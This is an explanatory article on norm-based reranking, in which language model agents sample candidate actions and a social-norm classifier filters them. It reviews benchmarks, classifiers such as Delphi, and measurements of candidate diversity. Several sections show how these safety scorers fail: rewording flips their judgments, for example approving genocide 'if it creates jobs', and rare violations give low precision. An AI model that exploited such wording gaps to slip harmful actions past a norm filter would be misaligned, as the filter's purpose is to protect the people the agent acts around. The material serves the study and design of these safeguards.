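# Choosing language model agents' actions by reranking candidates with a social-norm score

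## The basic procedure and the tools it uses

Norm-based reranking is a way of deciding what a language model agent does next. A language model agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly describing its situation to a language model and carrying out the action named in the model's output. With norm-based reranking, the agent draws several possible actions from the model instead of carrying out the first, scores each for how acceptable people would find it, and uses these scores to pick one or discard some. Researchers have tried versions of the method on characters in text adventure games, on robots and on chatbots. Its main advantage is that developers can add it to a finished model without retraining it. Its main weakness is that the agent can only choose among the actions the model has proposed.

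### One decision, step by step

For example, a household robot's owner might ask it to get the living room ready for guests. There is a stain on the floor tiles, the table is full of cups, and the owner's father is asleep on the sofa. The robot's software describes this situation in text and asks a language model for the next step. It sends the same request five times because language models pick their words partly at random and can give different answers. The software then assigns two numbers to each proposal. The values below are only illustrative.

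| Proposed next step | Task score | Norm score |
|---|---|---|
| Mix bleach with the ammonia cleaner and scrub the stain | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Tell the father to get off the sofa because he is in the way | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Carry the cups to the kitchen | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Scrub the stain with dish soap | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Do nothing until the father wakes up | 0.06 | 0.97 |

The task score measures how well a step serves the owner's request, and the norm score measures how acceptable people would find it. If the robot used only the task score, it would mix the two cleaners, which give off a toxic gas. With only the norm score, it would stand still until the father woke up, which offends nobody but does not advance the task. The software can use both scores by discarding every step with a norm score below 0.5 and then choosing the remaining step with the highest task score. This rules out the bleach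 and the rude remark, so the robot carries the cups to the kitchen.

Once the cups are in the kitchen, the software describes the new situation and the loop repeats with five new proposals. The stain is still on the floor and the bleach is still in the cupboard, so the dangerous proposal may well appear again. The check has to work at every step because one failure is enough to fill the room with gas.

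The *generator* is the language model that proposes actions, and the *candidate set* is the N actions it proposes at one step (here N = 5). A *norm model* gives each candidate a norm score, where higher means more acceptable. Some published systems instead compute the probability that an action is immoral, which can be subtracted from 1 to get a norm score. The *reranker* is the step that uses the norm score to order or discard candidates, and the *threshold* (0.5 in the example) is the score below which it discards them.

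Two further quantities describe the candidates the generator produces. The *acceptable rate*, p, is the probability that a single draw from the generator is acceptable in the given situation. *Coverage* is the probability that the candidate set contains at least one acceptable action. If the software makes N independent draws, coverage equals 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five draws, coverage is 0.99 when p = 0.6. When p = 0.1 it is only 0.41, and in the remaining 59% of cases even a perfect norm model would have no acceptable action to choose. The formula does not apply when the generator lists several actions in response to one request, because each action then depends on the ones before it. Both quantities refer to actions that are in fact acceptable, whereas a norm score is an estimate, so the norm model may score an acceptable action too low.

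The task score can be the generator's own probability for an action. In text games it is more often an action value, or *Q-value*, which estimates the total reward an agent will collect if it takes the action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. The agent learns these estimates by playing. After each move, it shifts the old estimate towards the reward it just received plus the best Q-value available in the next situation. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compute that best value over the next candidate set only, so an action that the generator never proposes does not affect the task scores either.

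### Forerunners in text generation

Reranking predates language model agents. Speech recognition and machine translation systems have long used one model to produce a list of likely outputs and another to reorder it, since the model that is good at producing candidates isn't necessarily the best at comparing them. Chatbots later adopted the method. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google dialogue model that illustrates both plain reranking and reranking with a safety check.

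Before fine-tuning, LaMDA sampled 16 independent replies and kept the one with the highest score, which depended on the reply's likelihood and length. Meena, an earlier Google chatbot, used the same method, called "sample-and-rank". After fine-tuning, LaMDA estimated the probability that each candidate reply was safe and dropped those below a threshold. It ranked the rest by 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting) and sent the top one to the user. It learned to estimate safety from crowdworkers' labels on 8,000 conversations, including some in which the workers deliberately tried to provoke bad replies.

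This is almost exactly the household robot's rule, with the safety probability as the norm score and the weighted sum as the task score. In LaMDA, a single network both generated and rated the replies, so rating took only a few extra tokens per reply. But the flaws that lead a network to generate a bad reply may well also lead it to rate that reply highly.

Agents in text games needed candidates because they could not score every possible command. Ammanabrolu and colleagues point out that a player can type on the order of 10^14 different commands at every step of a typical game such as *Zork I*. CALM, an agent from 2020, used a language model (GPT-2) to propose a short list of plausible commands and chose among them using a learned Q-value. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues added a norm model to CALM, which completed the loop. The stakes also differ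 from those in a conversation, because an action in a game changes the situation in which the agent makes its next choice.

### Norm models

A norm model takes a description of an action, often with some context, and returns a label or a number. This output predicts how the people who supplied the model's training labels would judge the action. Developers build norm models either by training a classifier on many such labels or by prompting a general-purpose language model to rate the action. Two models trained on labels, a classifier for the ETHICS dataset and a system called Delphi, appear throughout the literature on agents.

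*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset, which contains more than 130,000 examples on justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. CALM's norm model was trained on the commonsense part. Each commonsense example describes in the first person what somebody did, and the classifier predicts whether that person clearly should not have done it. Crowdworkers wrote about 10,000 scenarios of one or two sentences, pairing a clearly wrong act with one that is not clearly wrong. Another 11,000 longer scenarios come from a Reddit forum whose users vote on whether the poster was at fault, limited to posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

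The dataset excludes dilemmas by design. Its writers were steered away from topics such as mercy killing, and scenarios on which a second group of workers disagreed were removed. "I broke into a building" is labeled wrong, even though the speaker might be a firefighter. A norm model trained on such examples will probably give a rescue robot's best action a low score if the text doesn't mention the fire, and perhaps even if it does.

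A fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a modest-sized language model by current standards, correctly classified 90.4% of the ordinary commonsense test examples. On a harder test set, which the researchers had filtered to remove superficial cues, it got 63.4% right, where guessing gives 50%. The lower figure seems the safer guide for a reranker, because a generator's proposals do not come from the same crowdworkers as the ordinary test set. Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about 1,000 Reddit posts on which voters had split. Given one of these contested cases and one clear case, the classifier was less confident about the contested one 69% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A high-confidence norm score is therefore weak evidence that people agree about the action.

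Delphi is larger and covers a wider range of situations. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained this 11-billion-parameter language model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. Most of the judgments come from Social Chemistry, a dataset of rules of thumb about behaviour, and a small share come from the short commonsense scenarios in ETHICS. Given a situation, Delphi returns one of three classes (good, up to the individual, bad) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". The class probabilities can serve as norm scores. Delphi's judgments change with context, often sensibly. It judges that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save a child is okay, and that killing a bear to please a child is wrong.

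On unseen examples from the Norm Bank, Delphi's output matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time. GPT-4 reached 79.5%, but it had not been trained on the Norm Bank, so the comparison favours Delphi. Jiang and colleagues' automatic scoring also merged "good" with "up to the individual", so these figures show how well Delphi separates bad actions from the rest but not whether it orders the acceptable ones correctly. A reranker needs that ordering if it picks the action with the highest norm score instead of only discarding low-scoring ones. Another experiment in the same paper gives some evidence on ordering. The researchers used Delphi to choose among candidate sentences while GPT-2 wrote short stories, and human raters found the resulting stories 12.1% to 30.5% more prosocial than those of the strongest alternatives, with no loss in language quality.

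The labels come mainly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States, and Delphi's judgments reflect this. For example, it classes eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive. Small changes of wording can also reverse its judgments. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* repeats two examples from an earlier paper on Delphi, which judged torturing a cat in secret cruel but torturing a cat "if others don't see it" okay, and judged genocide okay "if it creates jobs". Such errors matter more for reranking than for answering single questions. If the generator words the same harmful act in five ways and the scorer mistakenly approves one of them, a reranker that keeps the highest norm score will choose that wording.

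Newer work still uses these datasets. For example, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models (2026)* takes its data from both the Norm Bank and ETHICS.

### Two benchmarks built from text games

Researchers testing whether reranking helps need a setting where they can measure both an agent's harmful actions and its progress. Jiminy Cricket, which Hendrycks and colleagues released together with their agent, consists of 25 text adventures that Infocom made in the 1980s. The player types commands, and the program replies with a description of what happens. A team of students spent six months reading the games' source code, more than 400,000 lines, and marked every place where the player does something morally relevant. Each mark records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder is rated 3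 and theft 2, and a failed attempt is rated one degree lower than the act itself, but never below 1.

The benchmark's *Immorality* metric adds up the degrees of all bad acts against others in one playthrough. An agent that kills a guard, steals a lamp and fails to steal a second one scores 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. *Percent Completion* measures progress as the share of the remaining points that the agent collects:

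Percent Completion = 100 × (final score − starting score) / (maximum score − starting score)

Agents start from five different places in each game, because they tend to get stuck early and would otherwise meet few of the marked situations. An agent that gets further may have to do more harm, so the researchers also report Immorality divided by Percent Completion. The games do reward some harmful actions, since 17.2% of the actions that earned points in the human experts' solutions were immoral.

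The labels make an *oracle scorer* possible, a norm score taken directly from the benchmark's annotations that shows what a perfect norm model would achieve. It is perfect only by the standard of those annotations, and readers of the game transcripts would often have judged differently. The students labelled acts without regard to the story so far, so breaking into a house is always labelled bad. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed crowdworkers 210 labelled moments, each with the 15 turns before it. The workers found 81% of them morally relevant and agreed with the good-or-bad label in 67% of cases, but matched the full label, including target and seriousness, in only 24%. Ammanabrolu and colleagues therefore dropped the degrees of seriousness from their own harm measure.

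MACHIAVELLI (Pan and colleagues, 2023) is much bigger. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 134 games with more than 572,000 scenarios, and 30 of the games serve as the test set. At each point the player chooses from a written list of options. Labels on the options cover thirteen kinds of ethical violation (among them deception, killing, stealing and spying), four kinds of power, and disutility, meaning harm to other characters' well-being. Researchers express each harm measure as a percentage of the average for an agent that picks options at random over 1,000 playthroughs, so a score of 60 for killing means 60% as many killings as in random play. They report progress separately, as the share of a game's available points that the agent earns.

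The two benchmarks test different parts of the loop. In MACHIAVELLI, the game's author writes the candidate actions, so an agent's result depends on how it scores them and weighs harm against points. In Jiminy Cricket, a CALM-style agent must first generate its own candidate commands, and a poor generator can fail to produce any acceptable ones.

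## How candidate actions are produced and how much they differ

An agent can build its candidate set in four main ways. It can generate short commands with a fine-tuned language model, score every entry in a fixed list of skills, take a menu of options from its environment, or ask a general-purpose model for several plans or options. These methods differ in how much computation they need and which actions they leave out. When the candidates are random draws from a model, their number does not reliably show how many different actions the agent can choose from.

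### Short commands from a fine-tuned model

CALM, the text-game agent to which Hendrycks and colleagues later added a norm model, uses a small language model trained on records of people playing. In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) trained a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 426 transcripts from ClubFloyd, a group that meets to play text games together. The transcripts cover 590 games and provide 223,527 examples of a situation paired with the command a player typed. Without this training, GPT-2 did not produce commands that the games could parse. The researchers tested the agent on 28 games that were not among the training games.

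At each step, the model reads the previous game text, the previous command and the current game text, then looks for the most probable next commands with *beam search*. This method builds commands one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, keeping the 40 most probable partial commands after each token until the commands are complete. The 30 most probable commands become the candidates, and the agent chooses among them using a learned Q-value. Beam search involves no randomness, so running it again on the same text gives the same 30 commands. The candidates all differ in wording, but some can mean the same thing, such as "take lamp" and "get lamp".

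Yao and colleagues measured what share of the valid commands this procedure finds. A command is valid if the game understands it and it changes something in the game. They followed a winning solution through each game and compared the candidates at every step with a full list of valid commands. With 15 candidates, the set contained around 30% of the valid commands. Increasing the number to 30 found about 10% more, so most valid commands were still missing, and a larger share of the candidates were invalid.

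The missing commands hurt the agent less than one might expect. Its average score, as a share of the maximum, was 5.6% with 10 candidates, 9.6% with 20, 9.4% with 30 and 9.2% with 40. Yao and colleagues think the first ten are mostly common commands such as "east", and that the more complex ones that solve puzzles only appear further down. Using more than 20 candidates did not raise the average score, though the best number varied from game to game.

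A norm-based reranker needs only one command that is acceptable and also serves the goal. But beam search leaves out the commands that players seldom type. If most players get past a guard by killing him, the command for getting past him peacefully may well be missing.

### Scoring every entry in a fixed list

A robot can only carry out the skills its developers have given it, so they can list every skill as a candidate instead of generating candidates. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) did this in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* for SayCan, a system for a mobile kitchen robot at Google. They describe 551 skills involving 17 objects, such as finding a sponge or opening a drawer, and used a subset of them in their experiments. At each step, the software computes the probability the language model assigns to each skill's description as the next line of the plan and multiplies it by the skill's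 affordance. The robot carries out the highest-scoring skill, and the software adds it to the plan and repeats the process until the highest-scoring entry is "done".

The list has no duplicates unless the developers wrote some, and chance doesn't affect which skills are candidates, because the software evaluates every skill at every step. Developers can make sure the list always includes something harmless, such as waiting or asking the owner. However, the robot can't do anything that isn't on the list.

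The method takes a lot of computation. Scoring all 551 skills at each step of a six-step plan would require 3,306 probabilities from the language model. Each one takes fairly little computation, since the request stays the same and only a few words at the end change. A norm model would add a similar number of scores, and the software couldn't compute them once and store them, because they depend on the situation. For example, vacuuming is fine in an empty room but rude if someone's father is sleeping there.

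Song, Sadler and colleagues (2022), in *LLM-Planner*, object to the amount of computation and the need for a complete list of actions. Their robot planner has eight types of high-level action, such as going to an object, picking it up or slicing it. In a kitchen with 30 known objects, that gives up to 240 combinations of action and object. The list also has to exist before the robot starts, when a robot in an unfamiliar home doesn't yet know what is in the cupboards.

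### Menus supplied by the environment

Some environments, such as MACHIAVELLI, give the agent a list of actions written by the game's author. Jericho, the software in which Yao and colleagues tested CALM, can build a list for games that don't have one. It combines the game's verbs with the objects present, tries each combination, checks whether anything changed, and then restores the saved game. This only works when the environment can be returned to an earlier state, so a robot couldn't use it to test irreversible actions such as mixing two cleaning products.

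An agent that used CALM's learning method but chose from Jericho's full list of valid commands averaged 13.0% of the maximum game score, against 9.4% for CALM. In 8 of the 28 games, however, CALM beat both this agent and another that relied on the full lists. Yao and colleagues suggest that CALM benefited from ignoring valid but pointless commands, such as throwing an egg at a sword.

Many computer tasks let an agent choose from a list of actions or write free text. In WebShop, a simulated online shop that researchers use to test agents, the agent can click any button on the current page or type its own search. Software could score every button, but it would need a generator to propose searches.

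### Whole plans and lists of options

A general-purpose language model can also write an entire plan at once. Song and colleagues give the model an instruction, a few worked examples and the permitted types of action, and it returns a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the potato, picking it up and going to the microwave. Their system uses a single plan, but repeating the request N times gives N candidate plans. The norm model can then score the steps of each plan together, which helps when each step seems harmless by itself, as when a robot fetches one cleaning product, fetches another and pours both into the same bucket.

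The drawback is that the robot commits to a plan before it has seen much of the room. Song and colleagues therefore ask for a new plan whenever a step fails or takes too long, and they add the objects seen so far to the request. In a system with a norm model, that model would have to check every new plan.

The other method is to ask for several actions in a single request. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that operate websites and desktop computers. The model is prompted to list between one and N next actions, ordered by its confidence. It should give one action if the next step is clear, and several only if it is stuck or earlier actions have failed. The actions have to differ in kind, for example by targeting different parts of the page. The model then checks the list for equivalent actions, such as two clicks at slightly different points on one button.

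Mei and colleagues introduced these restrictions to save money, because their agent simulates the consequences of each candidate before it acts. With three versions of Claude Sonnet, the restrictions cut the use of the simulation step by more than 80% and lowered the success rate on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. That trade is worthwhile when task success and expense are the only concerns. A norm-based reranker would lose more, because the model proposes alternatives only when it has low confidence that an action will work. If it has high confidence in an action that people would find unacceptable, the candidate set contains only that action.

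### Why ten draws can give two or three actions

Many agents simply send the same request several times. How much the answers vary depends on the model's probabilities and on two settings. At each point in a text, the model computes a raw score z for every possible next token, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the *temperature*. At T = 1 the software uses the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature makes the likely tokens even likelier, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. *Nucleus sampling*, also known as top-p sampling, keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their total probability reaches a chosen value, often 0.9, and discards the rest.

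Suppose the household robot has taken the cups to the kitchen and now has to deal with the stain. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that a single token determines which of three actions is produced. The bottom row gives the average number of different actions in ten draws.

| Next step | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix bleach with the ammonia cleaner and scrub | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
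| Scrub with dish soap | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Ask the owner how to clean the tiles | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Different actions in ten draws | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

At T = 1, ten draws give only about two different actions, and there is a 60% chance that none of the draws is asking the owner. With top-p at 0.9, asking the owner is never drawn, because the two most likely actions already account for 95% of the probability. Doubling the temperature makes rare actions more common, but it also makes the wording less coherent, because the temperature applies to every token in a sentence.

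Real actions are several words long, so the same action can appear in different wordings, which hides the repetition. Ten draws at T = 1 might contain the bleach seven times in four wordings, the dish soap twice in two wordings, and the question to the owner once. Comparing the texts gives seven different candidates, but there are only three different actions.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a formula for this kind of count. If n_u of the n draws lead to action u, then

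D = 1 − Σ_u n_u(n_u − 1) / (n(n − 1))

D is the probability that two draws picked at random from the set are different actions. In the example it is 1 − (42 + 2 + 0)/90 = 0.51. Treating each wording as a separate action would raise it to 0.91. The researchers group draws by what the environment executes to avoid this error.

Grouping actions by their results works well for game commands, but it can be too coarse for norms. Telling the father to get off the sofa and asking him whether he would be more comfortable in bed could both end with an empty sofa. A count based on results would treat them as the same action, although the norm model is partly meant to distinguish them.

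### How alike language models' answers are

The most extensive measurements of variety are of open-ended text, not actions. For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 requests that different people would answer differently, such as suggesting a name for a horse or recommending a car. They drew ten answers to each request from 20 models at a temperature of 1. Two answers counted as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A small classifier judged this, and agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix.

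Out of ten answers, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.88 different ones and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. Small models varied their answers much more. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 averaged 6.74 different answers, against 3.20 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Part of this variety came from poor answers. On a second measure, which counts only answers that are new and good, the small Llama model scored lower than GPT-4o. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact numbers may not hold for current ones.

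Zhang and colleagues also tried to get more varied answers from three of the larger models. Rewording the request or asking for unique answers made little difference. They got more variety by leaving the earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one each time. The models then gave about as many different answers as the eight researchers who had answered the same questions. For agents, this suggests that one request for a list of options is better for variety than many identical requests, though the list will probably also include options that the model rates as worse.

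Candidates drawn from several models may also overlap. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They compared the answers using sentence embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get a similarity close to 1. At a temperature of 1 and top-p of 0.9, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

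Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures overstate the problem. Any two answers to the same request are similar just because they share a topic, length and style. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a similarity above 0.8. The answers in *Artificial Hivemind* passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. People also often describe time as a river, but nobody has yet collected a comparable set of human answers.

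The two groups disagree about how models' metaphors about time are distributed. Jiang and colleagues describe two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models and found a river in 80.5% of them, followed by a long tail of rare alternatives. If the models had only two ideas, further draws would give a reranker nothing new to choose from. With a long tail, further draws will eventually produce something else, although it may take many. Most of the tail came from answers that offered several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 different comparisons never appeared in an answer that gave only one. This is another reason to ask a model for a list of candidates.

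Schaeffer and colleagues also reworded the request in five ways, for example by asking the model to answer as a poet who avoids clichés. The answers' embeddings moved further apart and the most common idea became less dominant, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. A developer who uses embeddings to measure the variety of a candidate set could therefore see an improvement even when the agent has gained few new options.

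### How alike agents' actions are

Agents' actions are usually more constrained than metaphors, and there is less evidence about these actions. The experiments below measured whether candidate actions differed or succeeded, not whether they were acceptable.

The most direct count of distinct commands comes from *State-OPD* (2026), which studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At every step of 64 attempts, the researchers collected 16 responses, each with written reasoning followed by a command such as "open drawer 1". In 44.3% of situations, all 16 responses gave the same command. When the researchers kept the first response's reasoning and redrew only the command, this share rose to 88.5%.

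An agent that draws several commands after a single stretch of reasoning has almost no choice among them, presumably because the reasoning already settles what to do. Redrawing the reasoning each time takes more computation, since the reasoning is usually much longer than the command. *State-OPD* reduced this computation by drawing extra responses only at the half of the steps where the model was least certain about its next tokens. This recovered 49% of the additional commands found by drawing 16 responses at every step, against 31% when the steps were picked at random. Like the prompt in *R-WoM*, this method provides no alternatives at a step where the model is confidently wrong. Qwen3-4B also solved only about 14% of the tasks before further training, and a stronger agent might behave differently.

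Edits to a document are somewhere between text and action. *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025) compared the edits that several models and human experts suggested for five documents. The differences between the models were small. GPT-4o's suggestions were the most varied on several measures, and the human experts' were the most varied on one. But the comparison favours the models, because the researchers sampled the models' suggestions to be as varied as possible and didn't ask the experts to aim for variety.

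Other experiments concern models that turn camera images directly into a robot's movements. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) drew four candidate movements at each decision and found that the spread within these sets was less than 0.5% of the spread across all the robot's movements, under all four sampling settings tested. A low percentage is expected, because reaching for a cup and closing a drawer will always differ far more than two attempts to reach for the same cup. The result mainly shows that changing the sampling settings did not make the candidates much more varied.

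Even small differences between candidate movements can decide whether a grip holds, so it matters whether some candidates succeed where others fail. In *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026), researchers drew eight candidate movements per situation and carried out each one twice. The eight were never all identical. In 20 situations, the difference between good and bad candidates held up across both runs, but chance alone would have produced about 15 such situations. The study covered only four tasks, and the researchers call these results exploratory.

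In *PlanDiv* (2026), where the researchers could check every outcome, one candidate movement succeeded in 76% of the starting situations, and at least one of eight succeeded in 86%. If every draw had a 76% chance in every situation, eight draws would almost never all fail. The failures must therefore be concentrated in certain situations, where the model tends to fail repeatedly. The researchers' explanation is that if the model strongly prefers one approach to a task, each new draw is mostly another attempt at that approach, so further draws do not help in situations where it cannot work.

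## How a norm model scores a candidate action

Some norm models receive only the action, while others also receive a description of the situation, a list of written rules or an image of the room. The choice of input strongly affects how often the scores are right.

### Inputs and outputs

The agent for Jiminy Cricket uses the shortest input. For the command "take lamp", Hendrycks and colleagues' software writes "I take lamp." and passes it to RoBERTa-large, the classifier trained on commonsense examples from ETHICS. The classifier scores how immoral the sentence is, and the software compares the score with a fixed threshold to decide whether the action counts as immoral. The input leaves out the room description and earlier moves, so the command gets the same score whether the lamp lies in an abandoned cellar or belongs to the person standing next to it. Because the score depends only on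 the command, the software can store it and reuse it for the rest of the game. But the classifier learned from ordinary prose, and clipped sentences such as "I take lamp." don't look much like it.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a RoBERTa-large model trained on a different part of ETHICS to estimate how pleasant a scenario is, and treated very unpleasant actions as immoral. Agents with this scorer did more harm overall, with an average Immorality of 2.44 against 1.90 for the commonsense scorer, but less of the most serious harm, such as murder (0.040 against 0.054). Acts this serious are rare with both scorers, so the difference may be partly chance, but it suggests that the two scorers catch different kinds of harm.

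A reranker needs a single number, so a developer who uses Delphi has to decide how to combine its three class probabilities, and the decision can change which action wins. Suppose Delphi gave the household robot's candidates these probabilities:

| Candidate | Good | Up to the individual | Bad | 1 − P(bad) | P(good) − P(bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the cups to the kitchen | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
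| Wake the father to ask if he needs anything | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The cups score higher under the first formula, and waking the father scores higher under the second. If the aim is to avoid harm, 1 − P(bad) is the natural choice. The other formula rewards kind acts, but it gives lower scores to ordinary chores, which are most of what a household robot does.

For MACHIAVELLI, Mujtaba and colleagues trained fifteen classifiers based on ModernBERT, a small language model that can read longer texts than RoBERTa. Each classifier receives the scenario and one of the available choices, up to 1,000 tokens in total, and estimates whether the choice involves one particular behavior, such as killing, spying or gaining money. Developers can then decide which behaviors matter without retraining anything. In a spy game, for example, they could allow spying but still discourage killing.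 However, training each classifier requires enough examples of its own violation, and some violations are rare.

### What context adds

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) measured how much a classifier improves when it reads more than the action. It uses 12,000 short stories collected from crowdworkers. Each story gives a norm, a situation, a person's intention, and two actions that achieve it, one that follows the norm and one that breaks it. Each action has a consequence. In one story, the norm is to keep pets on a leash, and James wants to tire out his energetic border collie. He either walks her on the leash for an hour or lets her off it so she can run around. A reader who doesn't know the norm could easily think that letting her off the leash is kinder.

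The researchers trained RoBERTa-large to label each action as moral or immoral. Half of the actions broke the norm, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. They used three test sets. The first contained norms unlike those in the training stories, the second contained actions without words typical of moral or immoral actions, and the third contained pairs of actions with very similar wording.

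| What the classifier reads | Unfamiliar norms | No telltale words | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Action and norm | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Action, norm, situation and intention | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| All of these and the consequence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Adding the norm cut errors on unfamiliar norms from 16% to 8%. Adding the situation and intention as well reduced them by one more percentage point, but reduced errors by four points on the test set without telltale words. Context seems to matter most when the wording of an action doesn't reveal the answer.

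The last row is misleading. The classifier reached 98% to 99% even when Emelin and colleagues gave it the consequences without the norm or the context. The crowdworkers had mostly given good actions pleasant consequences and bad actions unpleasant ones, so the classifier only had to recognise whether the consequence was pleasant. The researchers argue that this pattern is largely true to life. However, an agent has to choose an action before its consequence occurs. It could use a language model to predict the consequence, but a model that proposes a bad action because it fails to foresee trouble will probably predict a pleasant consequence for it.

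The second row is also somewhat optimistic, because each story comes with the one norm that separates its two actions. A robot would have to work out which of many norms applies. One approach is to give the scorer a long list of rules, which Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call a constitution in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. Their scorer receives the constitution, an image, a short description of the robot's role and an instruction, and answers whether the instruction violates the constitution. In one example, a robot cook with a 384-rule constitution is told to leave the kitchen while the stove is on. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that this was a violation, named the fire-hazard rule and suggested turning off the stove first.

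With the best constitution, the scorer agreed with human labels 84.3% of the time on ASIMOV, the benchmark the researchers built for this purpose. Agreement was lower with human-written constitutions and with no constitution. However, the same automatic process produced both the rules and many of the test questions, so the rules may work better on the benchmark than in an unfamiliar home.

ASIMOV also contains cases in which context reverses the right answer. Picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg is fine for a construction robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a butler robot clearing the dinner table. A scorer given only "I pick up the chainsaw." will be wrong in one of the two cases. The constitution check gives only a yes or no, which doesn't rank the acceptable candidates. Developers could use the model's probability of answering "yes" as a graded score, but they would have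 to test whether it orders actions sensibly.

### The same action in different words

A text score also depends on how someone describes the action. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, tested this with a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic about a badly behaved boy and a well-behaved one. The classifier gives a sentence one score for normative behaviour (behaviour that follows social norms) and one for non-normative behaviour, and the norm score is the first minus the second. Without further training, the classifier had correctly classified 83% and 85% of the examples in two other collections of text.

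The researchers built three small text games. To avoid influencing the scores with their own wording, they asked crowdworkers to rewrite the commands as sentences and kept three versions of each. In one game, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery. The peaceful route includes doing an informant a favour and persuading the robber to surrender, while the shorter one includes beating the informant and shooting the robber.

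One agent learned the game with its rewards multiplied by the norm score of each action. The researchers trained it separately with each of the three sets of sentences. With two sets, it learned a strong preference for the peaceful route. With the third, it learned a mixture of peaceful and violent actions, because the classifier had misclassified some of the sentences. The game, its commands and the rewards it offered were the same each time.

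A second agent used the norm score to rerank its actions at every step, with one of the three sentences picked at random, so the same action could move up the ranking at one step and down at another. This agent favoured the peaceful route overall, but less consistently than the agents that used the score to change their rewards.

Averaging the scores of several wordings looks like an easy remedy, but the averages that Al Nahian and colleagues report show its limits:

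| Command | Normative | Non-normative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore meeting | 0.320 | 0.190 | 0.130 |
| Pay attention | 0.331 | 0.208 | 0.123 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 | 0.035 |
| Prompt surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 | 0.015 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 | −0.086 |

Ignoring the meeting scores slightly above paying attention, and shooting the robbers scores above getting them to surrender. Going south has the lowest score of all 36 commands. Averaging scores over several wordings reduces errors that vary between them, but not errors they share. Newer classifiers should do better on such commands because they are trained on far more data than one comic strip. But Delphi was also sensitive to wording, and scoring errors matter more as the candidate set grows.

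### Rare violations and false alarms

Accuracy can make a norm model look better than it is when violations are rare. In the data of Mujtaba and colleagues, trespassing has nearly 100 positive examples and almost 20,000 negative ones. Their trespassing classifier has an accuracy of 93.5% and flags 96.6% of the choices that really involve trespassing, a share called *recall*. Out of 100 choices that involve trespassing and 20,000 that don't, it would correctly flag about 97. But its 6.5% error rate means about 1,300 mistakes, nearly all of them flags on choices that don't involve trespassing. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, is therefore only about 7%.

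The paper does not list precision, but it gives recall (R) and the F1 score, which combines the two. Precision follows from them:

Precision = F1 × R / (2R − F1)

| Violation | Recall | F1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.963 | 0.613 | 45% |
| Deception | 0.853 | 0.435 | 29% |
| Killing | 0.942 | 0.203 | 11% |
| Spying | 0.972 | 0.148 | 8% |
| Trespassing | 0.966 | 0.134 | 7% |
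| Stealing | 0.976 | 0.117 | 6% |
| Unfair treatment | 0.667 | 0.026 | 1% |

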